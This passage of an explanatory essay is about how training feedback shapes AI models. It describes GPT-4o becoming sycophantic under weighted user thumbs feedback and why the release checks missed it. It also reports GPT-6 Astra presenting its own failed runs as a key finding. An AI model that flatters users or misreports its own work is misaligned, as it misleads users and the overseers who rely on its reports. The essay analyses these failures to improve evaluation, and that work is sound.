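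Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs favour the flattering answer by 2 points. If the thumbs have a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still wins by 0.4. If the weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, and training then pushes the model towards flattery wherever the same choice arises. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.)

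The update went through three kinds of check that might have caught the problem:

- **Automated tests.** The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with users.** OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Some of OpenAI's own staff said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

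OpenAI released the update because users reacted favourably, and later called that decision wrong. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because its participants judged the model by much the same standard as the users whose approval had shaped it. The expert testers, the closest thing OpenAI had to trusted checks, did have doubts, but these were vague and the process gave them little weight against favourable numbers.

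In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

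It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version that left out only the thumbs signal. The user trial failed either way, because users liked the model regardless of what made it flatter them.

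### How much training still depends on people

OpenAI also pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible replies, as Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026). Part of their job is to make the model less sycophantic. An internal document describes OpenAI projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too.

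Developers don't publish what share of their training signal comes from people. Headcounts show that collecting human judgement is still a large operation, but they don't show how much influence it has, especially as the work is changing. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article about people who train AI to replace them, describes a move from rating answers to writing the criteria for a good one. Programs can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement the way they test code, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed standards. In one project, several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and lists of what made those answers ideal, often spending hours on each. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week.

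Written grading criteria spread each person's judgement over far more answers. If an engineer writes the criteria for a good code change and forgets to cover simultaneous saves, every grader who applies them, human or AI, will ignore a bug in how those saves are handled. The graders could still agree 99.8% of the time, as the experts did on MKA's objective requirements.

People also guide AI raters directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human-verified comparisons to guide AI models as they labelled a much larger set. In its early experiments, reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn superficial patterns such as text format.

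AI graders now come close to human levels of agreement on some tasks. MKA's grader matched human experts on 96.2% of verdicts. On GDPval's more open comparisons, an experimental grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five points less often than experts agreed with one another. But agreement depends on which people the grader is compared with. The three AI judges Jha tested agreed with crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with experts. They also reversed their preference on 24–45% of pairs when he swapped the order of the answers.

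An AI grader may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, and even the best models make serious ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a response-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If GPT-6 Astra graded that report, it would probably miss the mistake again, no matter how many copies of it were used. A developer who used it as a rater would then reward the same mistake in the next model.
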